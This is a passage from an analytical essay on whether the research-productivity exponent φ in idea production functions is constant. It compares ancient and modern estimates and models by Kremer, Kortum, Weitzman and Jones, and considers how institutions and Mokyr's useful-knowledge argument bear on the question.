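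Even if population is the right input for the ancient world, it is unclear whether ancient data can distinguish φ = 0.5 from φ = −2.1. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of population is proportional to population raised to the power b, where b = λ − γ(1−φ) and γ is the land share. The two values of φ give values of b that differ by 2.6 times the land share. The next table uses λ = 1, the land share of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for preindustrial England, and a hundredfold rise in population, which is roughly what happened between 10,000 BC and 1500.

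| Land share | b if φ = 0.5 | b if φ = −2.1 | Change in growth rate if φ = 0.5 | Change in growth rate if φ = −2.1 | Rise in δ that would hide the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.73 | −0.67 | 29 times as high | 22 times as low | 640-fold |
| 1/3 | 0.83 | −0.03 | 46 times as high | Slightly lower | 54-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 79 times as high | 24 times as high | 3.3-fold |

If the land share was one third or more, population growth would have accelerated strongly with φ = 0.5, but stayed about the same or slowed with φ = −2.1 and a constant δ. If the land share was 0.1, growth would have accelerated strongly with either exponent, and a 3.3-fold improvement in δ over more than 11,000 years would make the two exponents indistinguishable. The invention of writing alone might account for an improvement of that size.

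λ causes a similar problem. Lowering it from 1 to 0.75 reduces b by 0.25, which is about as much as the whole difference between the two exponents when the land share is 0.1.

The higher land shares seem more realistic for farming societies. With those shares, the population record should be informative about φ, but the estimate depends on the starting date. In Kremer's series, population grew 0.0045% a year just after 10,000 BC and 0.25% a year just after 1500. Those two points imply a b of about 0.86, which gives φ = 0.6 if the land share is one third. Starting instead from 4000 BC, when growth was already 0.069% a year, lowers b to about 0.31 and φ to −1.1.

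Davidson found a similar instability with a simpler version of Roodman's model that tracks only world output, Y. In this version, the growth rate of Y is roughly proportional to Y^B, so growth accelerates if B is positive and is exponential if B is 0. Before industrialization, income per person was flat, so output was proportional to population and B meant the same as Kremer's b.

| Sample | B | Implied φ (λ = 1, land share 1/3) |
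|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to the present | 0.55 | Not comparable, because incomes rose |
| 10,000 BC to 1600 | 0.18 | −1.5 |
| 5000 BC to 1600 | 0.50 | −0.5 |
| 1800 to the present | 0.03 | Not comparable, because incomes rose |

The 0.18 estimate of B has a standard error of only 0.02, but dropping the first 5,000 years raises the estimate to 0.50, so the standard error is clearly a poor guide to the real uncertainty. In the calculation from Kremer's series, dropping the early millennia lowered b instead. Still, none of the estimates from data ending in 1600 reaches 0.83, the value that a φ of 0.5 would require with this land share. At least in Davidson's fits, the preindustrial φ is below zero.

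### One constant, badly measured

The simplest explanation of the gap is that φ never changed and researchers have measured it badly. The best case for this compares the preindustrial record after 4000 BC with the corrected American figures. With λ = 1 and a land share of one third, the preindustrial estimate is about −1.1. The American estimate is about −1.5 once research spending is deflated by the faster-growing wage that Bloom and colleagues tried in their appendix. If λ is 0.75 in both eras, the estimates are about −0.3 and −0.9. These differences are well within the error of either estimate.

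A constant φ near −1 fits industrialization less well. With the figures used earlier for England, it implies productivity growth of about 2.4% a decade in 1810–1860, compared with an estimated 5%, so δ would have had to double to match the estimate. It also doesn't explain the stagnation before 1600, but no constant φ does when δ is fixed and population is the research input.

Roodman's simpler model has a single B for all of history, which allows a test of a constant exponent at each date. The test fits the model to the data up to that date, forecasts the next observation and records the true value's percentile among the forecasts. Davidson reports that world output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and between the 20th and 30th percentiles in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019. If the errors were independent, as the model assumes, the chance of three in a row above the 90th percentile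 would be one in a thousand.

These runs show that something besides independent shocks affected growth for decades at a time, but it need not have been a change in φ. A lasting rise in δ could produce the first run. The fall in birth rates could produce the second, because the model has more output always leading to more people. If φ was constant, then other parts of the equation must have undergone large and lasting changes.

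### A gradual decline

Perhaps φ fell as technology advanced, because each advance gave less help with the next. The drop in φ_A from 0.2 to −1.3 to −3 seems to support this. Davidson points out that φ could vary between, say, −3 and 1 without growth dying out or exploding.

But a gradual decline should make φ highest in the oldest data, and the estimates that end in 1600 don't fit that pattern. B is 0.18 or 0.50 before 1600 and 0.03 after 1800, but 0.55 for the two periods together. A long sample can yield a higher exponent than either of its halves if growth jumped between them, because the fitted curve has to become steep to connect a slow period with a fast one. The φ_A of 0.2 for the full period may be too high for the same reason.

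British industrialization is also hard to reconcile with this account. If δ stayed constant, English growth after 1810 fits a φ between 0 and 1, which is higher than most preindustrial estimates. φ would then have risen before it fell.

Davidson calculates that in the models of Jones and Kremer, growth stops accelerating once population no longer rises with output, whether φ is 0.5 or −2. In these models, the fall in birth rates is enough to explain the slowdown in acceleration since about 1900, so the slowdown isn't separate evidence of a decline in returns. Davidson also says the models "comfortably" produce acceleration with φ = −2 while population still responds to output. "Comfortably" seems too strong, because they do so only if the land share is below 0.32.

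Modern data could in principle show whether φ was still declining. If φ fell at a steady rate from 0.5 in 1800 to −2.1 in the early 1970s, the middle of the American sample, it would have fallen by about 1.3 within that sample. The standard error of Erdil and colleagues' estimate is about 2.5, so a change of that size would be too small to detect. Even a detectable change might come only from the units in which technology is measured. A gradual decline is therefore hard to refute, but almost all of the evidence can be explained without one.

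### Separate regimes

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed that growth stayed at a low, roughly constant rate for thousands of years and then rose to a much higher rate between about 1500 and 1900, rather than accelerating smoothly over a long period. The economist Robin Hanson has a related model in which world output passed through a series of exponential phases, including one that began with farming and another that began with industry.

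Davidson thinks the output data look more like a smooth increase, but considers them too uncertain to be strong evidence. French income per person, one of the few long series for a leading economy, looks more like a step around 1800. Garfinkel examined the preindustrial evidence in more detail, found very little sign of smooth acceleration and judged the data highly unreliable. Davidson's own fit to the years before 1600 practically rules out exponential growth, but it treats guesses about ancient output as measurements. The shift from 0.18 to 0.50 is a good reason not to rely on that fit.

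It is tempting to read a step in growth as a step in φ, with 0.5 on one side and −2.1 on the other. Kremer's equation points to a different conclusion. If growth was constant while population rose, b was 0. With λ = 1, this means

φ = 1 − 1/γ

A land share of one third then gives φ = −2, almost exactly the modern American estimate. So if Garfinkel is right about the ancient growth rate and land mattered about as much as Kremer's high estimate implies, the disagreement between the eras disappears. The change between regimes would be a jump in δ or in the share of people doing research. With a land share of 0.54, φ would be about −0.9, which is still much closer to modern estimates than 0.5 is.

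This account has to explain what raised δ and why it rose when it did. One candidate is the rising payments to inventors in Jones's model, but he included them to fit the history, so they aren't independent evidence. Other candidates are energy from coal, printing and the spread of experimental science.

It also has to explain why growth stayed flat for so long before the jump. Population rose about sixtyfold between 4000 BC and 1500. If the growth rate didn't change, the greater difficulty of finding ideas must have cancelled out the larger number of inventors almost exactly. A slight acceleration would be less of a coincidence and would also fit the data.

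Garfinkel's broader objection is that Kremer's approach leaves out most of what economic historians discuss, including institutions, culture and sources of energy. Economists can reply that A already includes anything that raises output from given inputs. That fairly describes how they measure technology, but it doesn't explain how institutions change. People can adopt or abandon a patent system, and there is no obvious reason for its effect on invention to follow the same φ as improvements in ploughs or engines.

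Of the three accounts, a roughly constant and negative φ with large changes in δ needs the fewest ad hoc assumptions. It fits the estimates from within each era, and explaining England's break around 1600 already requires a change in δ or in who was doing research. Its weakness is that it depends on the land share. If that share was about 0.1, constant growth before 1500 would imply a φ of about −9, and the estimates from the two eras would differ in the opposite direction.

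## The case that the exponent is a property of the ideas themselves

If nature determines how hard ideas are to find, φ should stay the same when patent law, universities and research budgets change. The most explicit version of this argument treats research as sampling. It assumes that every possible technology, discovered or not, has some productivity, and that these productivities form a fixed distribution. Researchers draw from it at random, and people use the best technology found so far, so a new draw matters only if it beats the current best. The shape of the distribution then determines φ, regardless of who does the research.

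### Kortum's search model

*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) used this approach to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In the model, ideas arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Each idea is for a random product, has a random quality, and earns a patent only if it is better than every earlier idea for that product.

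Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, shows that the chance of a record doesn't depend on the distribution. If draws are independent, any of the first K is equally likely to be the best, so the Kth has a 1/K chance of beating the rest. The expected number of records after K ideas is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K ≈ ln K + 0.58

which is about 5 for the first 100 ideas and 10 for the first 10,000. Keeping records coming at a constant rate therefore takes exponentially growing research. People usually describe fishing out as taking the easiest ideas first, but Kortum's researchers pick at random. Ideas get harder to find only because the standard they have to beat keeps rising.

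The distribution does affect the size of each record. A constant flow of patents produces constant percentage growth only if the typical percentage improvement is the same however good the current best idea is. Kortum proved that only the Pareto, or power-law, distribution has this property. In a power law, the share of ideas better than x is x^(−β), where a higher β means a thinner tail and rarer good ideas.

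Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a general rule for how the best idea improves. After K draws, the best productivity, Z, is roughly the level that a share 1/K of all ideas exceeds. With a power law this gives Z = K^(1/β). If each unit of research adds one draw, so that dK/dt = L, then

dZ/dt = (1/β) · L · Z^(1−β)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and

φ = 1 − β

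A φ of −2.1 corresponds to a β of 3.1, and a φ of 0.5 to a β of 0.5. The next table applies Jones's rule to a power law with β = 3 (φ = −2) and to two distributions with thinner tails.

| Ideas tested | Best so far, power law (β = 3) | Best so far, exponential tail | Best so far, normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 20.7 | 6.0 |
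| 1 trillion | 10,000 | 27.6 | 7.0 |

With the power law, every thousandfold increase in testing multiplies the best productivity by ten. With the exponential tail, the same increase adds 6.9, a gain of 100% at first, then 50%, then 33%. The exponential tail gives dZ/dt = L · e^(−Z), so φ measured locally is −Z, which falls from about −7 in the first row to −28 in the last. Under direct sampling, assuming a constant φ below 1 therefore means assuming a power-law tail. Romer's φ = 1 needs an even thicker tail, in which doubling the number of ideas tested squares the best productivity. Jones derives this case but doesn't think it is realistic, partly because it implies far more inequality in firm size than exists.

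### What the size of improvements implies

The model also links φ to the size of a typical improvement. When a draw from a power law beats the current best, the median improvement is a factor of 2^(1/β).

| φ | β | Median improvement when someone sets a record |
|---|---|---|
| −6.2 (corn) | 7.2 | 10% |
| −2.1 (whole American economy) | 3.1 | 25% |
| 0.5 (Jones's 10,000-year model) | 0.5 | 4 times as good |
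| 0.8 (computer chips) | 0.2 | 32 times as good |

A new corn variety could plausibly yield 10% more than the previous best, but it is implausible that chips typically improved 32-fold in a single step, since transistor counts doubled about every two years in fairly regular steps. The high φ for chips therefore probably did not come from independent draws from a fixed distribution. More likely, each generation of chips changed what engineers could try next.

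The same objection applies to a φ of 0.5 for all of history, because few farming improvements can have quadrupled the output of whatever they improved. Kortum restricts β to values above 1, which keeps the average improvement finite and rules out any φ of zero or more. So the sampling argument fits a negative φ much better than a positive one, but it doesn't determine how negative φ is. Kortum notes that econometric estimates of 1/β, the percentage gain in productivity from 1% more accumulated research, are generally below 0.1. That would put φ below −9, and industrial research would then explain only 10 to 20% of observed productivity growth.

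### Weitzman's recombination

In Kortum's model, researchers draw each idea independently of what people already know. Researchers in Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) instead make new ideas by combining old ones, much as an agricultural research station cross-pollinates existing plants. A successful combination becomes an ingredient for later ones.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives the example of a society with 100 ideas, which can form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, the society gains 49 ideas. The resulting 149 ideas allow 6,076 pairs that nobody has tried, which yield 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five rounds and then explodes.

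The number of pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of ideas. If people tested a fixed share of all pairs each year, φ would be about 2, where A is the number of ideas. But if each test cost $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020 could test only 21 million pairs a year, and there are 153 million to test in the sixth round. From then on, spending limits progress. Each unit of spending yields a constant number of useful ideas, so φ is 0 if research is measured in goods, or 1 if it is measured in people whose wages rise with A.

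In this model, φ changes between eras even though the rules for combining ideas and the researchers stay the same. φ is higher in the distant past, as the puzzle requires, but its levels are wrong, because when people are the input, φ becomes negative only if the useful share of combinations falls. The essay points out that this share need not be constant. If it falls in proportion to A^(−h), φ for people is 1 − h, and h would have to be about 3.1 to match the American estimate. The exponent would then come from an assumption about h, and combination would explain little of it.

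The early phase also fits poorly with the ranking of Kremer's five isolated regions. If people could test every pair, a larger population would not have sped up discovery.

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) apply a similar model to the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods more or less at random, by a process that has not changed for at least 200,000 years. The result is a very long period of slow change and then, with certainty, a sudden takeoff. Britain's acceleration therefore need not mean that its institutions improved. But the model explains only why a takeoff had to happen eventually, not when or where. The model also needs something like Weitzman's limit on testing to explain why growth in the leading economies later stopped accelerating.

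### Jones's recipes

Jones combines the two approaches. Ideas are recipes, and N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, because each ingredient is either included or left out. Each recipe's productivity is drawn from a fixed distribution, but that distribution can have a thin tail.

A normal distribution shows how the two forces offset each other. Researchers have to go through about 3.5 million recipes on average to beat a productivity of 5, and about 10^23 to beat 10. It takes 22 ingredients to make 3.5 million recipes and 77 to make 10^23. Doubling productivity from 5 to 10 requires vastly more recipes but only about 3.5 times as many ingredients, and this factor approaches 4 as productivity rises.

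More generally, suppose the share of recipes better than x is e^(−x^k). An exponential tail has k = 1, and a normal tail behaves like k = 2. The best productivity is then proportional to N^(1/k). For the ingredients, Jones assumes an equation of the familiar form:

dN/dt = α · L^λ · N^(φ_N)

Here φ_N describes how the ingredients already evaluated affect the evaluation of more. Converting from ingredients to productivity with the rule for changing units gives

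φ = 1 − k · (1 − φ_N)

So φ is constant even without a power law. With a normal tail, a φ of −2.1 corresponds to a φ_N of −0.55, and a φ of 0.5 corresponds to a φ_N of 0.75.

This is the most appealing account of a constant φ, because normal and exponential distributions are common, while power laws need a special explanation. But only k comes from the distribution of ideas. Jones takes φ_N as given, and it could just as easily reflect how researchers learn and work as any property of the ingredients. The result also doesn't hold for every distribution. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, the tail is so thick that growth accelerates without limit. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans, the tail is so thin that productivity rises by constant amounts even when N grows exponentially.

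The harder problem is evaluating all those recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss bad combinations at a glance, as chess grandmasters dismiss bad moves, and spend time only on promising ones. If every recipe took real resources to check, growth would slow, because resources can't grow as fast as 2^N. The essay also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which progress slows as the number of possibilities grows and people become worse at searching them. A constant φ in Jones's model therefore depends on researchers' skill at dismissing bad combinations, which weakens the claim that the ideas alone determine it.

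### Evidence on tails and combinations

The two kinds of tail imply different patterns of patenting. In Kortum's model, improvements are large enough that a constant number of patents a year sustains steady growth. With thin tails, improvements become proportionally smaller, so steady growth requires a rising number of patents each year.

Kortum set out to explain why American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the total with foreign inventors was 390,000. Jones argues that in Kortum's model such an increase would have raised economic growth about eightfold. Changes in patent law explain some of the rise, but patenting also grew between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. A separate count of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over a century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

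On balance this favours thin tails, but profit margins are evidence against them. With thin tails, the best technology's percentage lead over the second best shrinks towards zero, and in standard models firms' markups over cost shrink with it. Jones accepts that this prediction doesn't match the facts and calls for a new theory of markups. Neither kind of tail fits all the evidence, so economists can't yet infer φ from the distribution of inventions.

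The evidence that combination matters is stronger. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, breaks anti-allergy drugs down into functional groups, the chemical parts that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups already in use and 13% introduced a new group. New groups became rarer over time while combinations became more common. In a model fitted to these data, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and eventually stops it. This suggests that a field can run short of new components long before it runs short of new products. The evidence doesn't reveal φ, because counting combinations doesn't measure how much better each drug is, and drugs with new groups were worth more.

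### Whether the distribution keeps its shape

A constant φ requires the odds of a given percentage improvement to follow the same rule at every level of technology. There is little direct reason to expect this. Kortum chose the power law because steady growth and steady patenting required it, so growth isn't independent evidence for the power law. The essay's reason for a normal distribution is that a technology's productivity may average the effects of many parts. Averages tend towards a normal distribution, but the approximation is best near the middle and worst in the far tail, where the records are.

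The shape clearly can't stay the same in a field with a physical limit. Suppose productivity Z has a maximum of 1 and ideas are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Jones's rule then gives a local φ of −2Z/(1−Z), which is −2 halfway to the limit and −18 nine tenths of the way there. Data from the middle of such a field would give a φ close to the American one, but projecting that value forward would be wrong.

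The American data can't rule out a changing φ of this kind. With an exponential tail and direct sampling, φ becomes more negative in proportion to productivity, so a φ centred on −2.1 would have gone from about −1.2 to −3.6 as TFP tripled. That range is within the standard error of Erdil and colleagues' estimate.

Jones defends a single fixed distribution on philosophical grounds. All past and future technologies belong to one set, and each has its own productivity. Apparent shifts in the distribution reflect the order of discovery, since nobody could have invented the smartphone before the telephone and the semiconductor. This is a reasonable claim about which technologies are possible, but φ depends on which ideas researchers can reach at a given time, and those can change even if the full set is fixed.

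Kortum left such shifts out only for simplicity, and he suggested that discoveries might create general knowledge that improves the distribution. *Innovation as a search process*, a textbook treatment of his model, shows that φ is 1 if the worst idea researchers would consider always improves in proportion to the current best. A constant number of researchers then keeps finding improvements at a constant rate.

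Intermediate cases are easy to work out. If the quality of the worst idea considered rises in proportion to A^s, then

φ = 1 − β · (1 − s)

With a β of 3.1, φ is −2.1 when s is 0 and 0.5 when s is about 0.84, so the same tail can produce either of the two values that started the puzzle. The ideas view holds only if the ideas also determine s, but s describes how well researchers use past discoveries to aim their search, and people can presumably get better or worse at that.

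### New fields and resets

Discoveries may also open new fields with plenty of easy improvements as old fields run out of them. Jason Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, argues that some areas of innovation slow down but people keep discovering new ones. General-purpose technologies such as electricity, and instruments such as the microscope, are the obvious candidates for opening new fields.

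The effect on φ can be very large. In a field with β = 3, doubling productivity takes about 8 tests, and raising it tenfold takes 1,000. If a new field with the same tail opens after every doubling and starts from the level already reached, a tenfold gain takes only about 27 tests. Within each field φ is still −2, but for the economy as a whole it is 1, because every doubling takes the same number of tests. If opening each new field takes twice as much research as opening the last, the overall φ approaches 0 instead.

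Estimates from single fields therefore can't determine φ for the whole economy. The estimate for the American economy as a whole does include new fields, and it is still about −2.1. Resets in the twentieth century were evidently too rare, too small or too expensive to keep research productivity constant. Cancer research, where productivity rose and later fell, may show what a reset looks like in a single area.

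Resets are compatible with the ideas view if the structure of knowledge determines when new fields open. But opening a field also requires someone to build an instrument or fund basic science. If societies devote different shares of their research to opening fields, they can have different exponents even with the same set of possible ideas.

The large differences in φ between fields are evidence against a universal constant. They are still consistent with the exponent being a property of the ideas, since the distribution of ideas can have a different tail for corn than for computer chips. But the aggregate exponent would then be constant only if the mix of fields stayed the same or changes in the mix cancelled out. Jones describes such differences in φ between industries as an underexplored area of growth research.

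### The constant exponent as a convenience

A constant φ is appealing in large part because it helps explain steady growth. But semi-endogenous theory doesn't need φ to be exactly constant. As Davidson points out, φ can drift within a range below 1 without ending growth or making it explode. With λ = 1 and research growing 4% a year, a decline in φ from −1 to −3 would lower steady growth from 2% to 1%.

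Steady American growth is also weaker evidence for a constant φ than it seems. Jones calculates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of growth in income per person since 1950. The rest came from more education, a larger share of people in work and in research, and better use of talent, none of which can rise forever. Because these temporary sources supplied most of the growth, φ could have changed moderately while total growth stayed near 2%.

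Groth, Koch and Steger (2006), in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, argue that economists should not treat exponential growth as the only regular kind. In their example, which uses Jones's 1995 model with zero population growth, L is constant. If φ is below 1, A^(1−φ) then rises by the same amount each year, so technology grows linearly if φ is 0 and with the square of time if φ is 0.5. A constant exponent can therefore produce regular growth even when the growth rate changes. The growth rate could also stay steady for a century while the exponent varied.

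### How a change in the ideas would show up

Kortum's model suggests a way to distinguish a change in the ideas from a change in the researchers. How often people set records depends on how fast they test ideas, while the size of the records depends on the tail of the distribution of ideas.

| What changes | How often people set records | Typical size of a record | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
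| Researchers permanently test ideas twice as fast | Twice as often at first, then back to the old rate | Unchanged | Only where research improved |
| The tail becomes thinner above some level of technology | Unchanged | Smaller | Wherever people reach that level |
| A new field opens with the same tail | More often for a while | Unchanged | Wherever people can enter the field |

If β rose from 0.5 to 3.1 and φ fell from 0.5 to −2.1, the median improvement from a new record would shrink from fourfold to 25%. A change that large should be visible in long data series on crop yields, the cost of light or the speed of ships. It should also appear at the same level of technology in different countries, even if they reached that level decades apart and under different laws.

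The test is hard to apply. Historians of early periods mostly know about the large improvements, so records from those periods would look bigger even if the tail had never changed. Researchers who learn to aim at more ambitious targets would also set larger records without any change in the ideas.

Better data are starting to appear. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract the dates and places of innovations throughout human history from Wikipedia articles. They find that innovation was far more concentrated than population or output, with one continent or a few countries producing over half of it for much of history. Innovations per person also differ widely among advanced economies today. Since those economies can draw on much the same ideas, the differences probably reflect δ or the share of people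 doing research. Learning anything about φ would also require measuring how much each innovation improved on what came before.

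## Whether institutions change the exponent or only the pace of research

Patent laws, scientific societies and research grants can all speed up invention, but they may act on different terms of the idea production function. Institutions can raise s, the share of people who do research, by making research pay. They can raise δ by making each researcher more effective, or φ by making past discoveries more useful to later researchers. A rise in s or δ speeds up growth for a while and leaves the level of technology, A, permanently higher, because A is proportional to (δ · s^λ)^(1/(1−φ)) in steady growth. Doubling δ eventually raises A by 25% if φ is −2.1, and fourfold if φ is 0.5. A rise in φ also increases the long-run growth rate.

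### Patents, experiments and printing

Patents and prizes can raise s by drawing people into research. Jones's 10,000-year model relies on this effect to explain when living standards rose, but Mokyr and Voth, in *Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870*, doubt that patents mattered so much. British patents were expensive and hard to defend, and most inventions went unpatented. Many natural philosophers wanted credit for their discoveries but refused to profit from them.

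Mokyr and Voth also object to the history that the model implies. In Jones's fitted series, the share of income going to inventors falls from 0.44% to zero between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, the period of the scientific revolution. It then rises, halves in the nineteenth century and jumps twelvefold to 5% in the twentieth. The twentieth-century jump fits the growth of organized research, but the earlier movements seem to result from attributing everything to one channel.

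The experimental method, for example, changed δ. Isaac Newton and other leading thinkers of the seventeenth century still worked on alchemy, but by the nineteenth century chemists knew enough not to. If half of all research effort goes into projects that cannot work, a method that exposes them early doubles δ at any level of technology.

It is harder to tell whether printing and scientific societies changed the exponent or only the pace of research. Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, distinguishes how much a society knows, how many people know it, and how hard it is for anyone else to find out. Printing made finding out easier, and so did groups such as the Birmingham Lunar Society, where scientists met manufacturers.

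Whether cheaper access changes δ or φ depends on how it scales. Suppose researchers can reach only A^a of the existing stock of knowledge, where a is at most 1. What they reach helps them with an exponent of h, while fishing out makes new ideas harder to find with an exponent of −f. Then

φ = a·h − f

A library that doubles the knowledge researchers can reach at every level of A multiplies the flow of ideas by 2^h, which changes δ but not φ. Easier access changes φ only if it raises a, which means slowing or stopping the decline in the share of knowledge researchers can reach as knowledge accumulates. With h = 1.5 and f = 2, raising a from 0.5 to 1 raises φ from −1.25 to −0.5.

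### How improving institutions distort the estimate

Suppose institutions improve as technology advances, so that δ = δ₀ · A^μ. With s · L as the number of researchers, the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ₀ · s^λ · L^λ · A^(φ+μ)

An economist who treats δ as constant will report φ + μ instead of φ. The table shows a case where the true φ is −1, μ is 1.5 and the number of researchers is fixed.

| Technology (A) | Effect of technology alone (A^−1) | Effect of institutions (A^1.5) | Yearly addition to A |
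|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 64 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The last column rises with the square root of A, so the economist reports a φ of 0.5. But if institutions stopped improving, each further doubling of A would halve the yearly addition instead of raising it by 41%.

If population rises a hundredfold in a Malthusian economy with a land share of one third, technology rises about 4.6-fold, and this explanation requires δ to rise tenfold. A tenfold gain is easy to believe over more than 11,000 years that included the invention of writing, mathematics and printing. With a land share of 0.54, δ would have to rise 42-fold, which is harder to accept. Much of the increase probably came after 1600, which would help explain why the positive estimates of φ all come from samples that include industrialization.

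A modern loss of efficiency would bias the estimate the other way. If the true φ is −1 and δ fell in proportion to A^(−1.1), American data would show −2.1. This would require δ to have fallen by a factor of about 3.3 while TFP roughly tripled. A single true exponent could then produce both of the estimates that started the puzzle.

Whether φ + μ is the wrong exponent depends on why δ changed. Historically, some changes came from better technology and others had unrelated causes. If better technology made paper and presses cheaper, and cheap books made researchers more effective, the improvement belongs in φ, because it is part of how existing technology affects the search for more. If a parliament reformed the law for unrelated reasons while technology happened to be advancing, the reported exponent reflects a coincidence and will forecast badly.

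### Mokyr's argument about useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr makes the best-known case for a change in φ itself, although he does not put it in those terms. His *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (2005) divides useful knowledge into propositional knowledge, which is what people know about nature, and prescriptive knowledge, which is instructions for making things. Each technique rests on some propositional knowledge, its epistemic base. When the base is narrow, people know that a technique works but not why, so they improve it by trial and error and waste effort on things that cannot work. Before 1750, for example, people made iron without metallurgy and dyes without organic chemistry.

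Mokyr compares the epistemic base to a fixed factor of production. While it stays fixed, inventive effort has diminishing returns and perhaps a ceiling. He thinks this is why the wave of inventions in the fifteenth century levelled off. The inventions of 1765–1790 could have ended the same way, with the economy settling into early spinning machines, wrought iron and stationary steam engines. Instead, the self-acting spinning mule followed in 1825, the hot blast for iron furnaces in 1829 and the telegraph in the late 1830s.

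Adding propositional knowledge, B, to the equation turns this into a claim about φ:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(φ₀) · B^β

If B is fixed, the exponent on A is φ₀. If technology also helps science, so that B grows in proportion to A^θ, the exponent becomes

φ = φ₀ + βθ

Easier access to science raises β, because inventors can use more of what scientists know. Better instruments raise θ. Mokyr's Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), gives several examples of the loop. Evangelista Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure and Otto von Guericke's vacuum pump led to Denis Papin's model steam engine. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope lens of 1830 let biologists see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography contributed to more than 20 Nobel Prizes, including the one for the structure of DNA.

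A higher φ would make bursts of invention last longer. Suppose a burst raises growth from a steady 0.1% a year to 1%. Growth then falls halfway back to 0.1% in about 32 years if φ is −2, but takes about 190 years if φ is 0.5. An observer would see the burst fade in the first economy but might never see it end in the second.

But continued progress after 1800 does not establish that φ rose. English productivity grew only about 0.5% a year between 1810 and 1860, and slow growth uses up easy ideas slowly. After a one-time boost, growth at that rate would take about 60 years to fall by half, even with a φ of −2. Population was also rising quickly, which would have helped sustain growth, as would a series of separate improvements in δ. The better evidence for Mokyr comes from the histories of particular inventions, which show that science helped inventors more as the nineteenth century went on.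 That supports a positive β, but nobody has measured β or θ.

Mokyr says in the lecture that the loop "possibly diverges", meaning that growth could keep accelerating. That would require φ to be above 1, which is hard to reconcile with the American record of rising research effort without faster growth. Mokyr also wrote in earlier work that widening the base of a given technique eventually brings diminishing returns. The loop may have raised φ considerably and still left it well below 1.

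### Encyclopedia subscribers and the growth of French cities

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested whether places with more people interested in useful knowledge grew faster. They matched 193 French cities with known 1750 populations to a publisher's list of subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French compendium of science and crafts. In the 85 cities with at least one subscriber, subscriptions ranged from 0.5 per thousand people in Strasbourg to 16.3 in Valence.

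Between 1750 and 1850, cities with subscribers grew by about 67% and cities without them by about 30%. Larger cities were more likely to have a subscriber, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer also compared cities of similar size and location. Those with subscribers ended up 16% to 28% larger than their matches. In regressions that control for ports, universities and early printing, a city with many subscribers (the 75th percentile of cities that had any) grew about 35% more over the century than a city with none, or about 0.3% a year.

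Other results suggest that the subscriptions capture more than wealth or general education. Literacy did not predict city growth, and noble families predicted it only in places that also had many subscribers. In a survey of about 14,000 firms from 1839 to 1847, firms in places with more subscribers were more productive, but only in industries where British patents show rapid innovation.

The link was much weaker before 1750, which is the most interesting result for φ. If access affected only δ, the advantage should have been proportionally as large in both periods, so its growth could mean that access also affects φ. However, French industrialists were mostly adopting British machines, and people who understand science gain more when new machines arrive quickly. City growth therefore measures how fast ideas spread more than how hard they were to find. It also includes people who moved from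 other places, so the national gain was probably smaller than the gap between cities.

In Squicciarini and Voigtländer's study, subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie* mainly indicate where educated elites already lived, since places with scientific societies before 1750 later had more subscribers. They do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* caused the growth. Rosenberger's thesis on the same period tests whether the books themselves had an effect. It uses differences in supply, which depended on whether a city had booksellers who could buy wholesale from the publishers, and concludes that encyclopedias did cause cities to grow. This is closer to a test of access costs, but like Squicciarini and Voigtländer's study, it measures city growth rather than invention.

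### Growth before the reforms

If English productivity began to rise around 1600, the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown, came too late to have started that growth. Many accounts credit the revolution, but Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the expansion of trade.

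Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"*, replies that 1688 was one step in a long process. He counts the Tudor reforms of government in the 1530s, the Statute of Monopolies of 1623 and the Petition of Right of 1628 among the earlier steps. He also doubts that wages measure productivity well, because medieval labour markets were far from competitive. The reply is reasonable history, but it makes the institutional explanation harder to test, because if reforms were under way in every generation from the 1530s on, some reform will precede growth whenever it began.

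The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on access to knowledge. Mokyr and Voth cite research finding that book production per person in Europe rose 10- to 100-fold after movable type was invented in the fifteenth century, yet English productivity then stayed flat for more than a century. Printing could still have raised φ, since a higher exponent makes little difference until technology starts to advance. For the same reason, a higher φ could not have started growth by itself. Something else must have raised δ or s, or brought in ideas from abroad.

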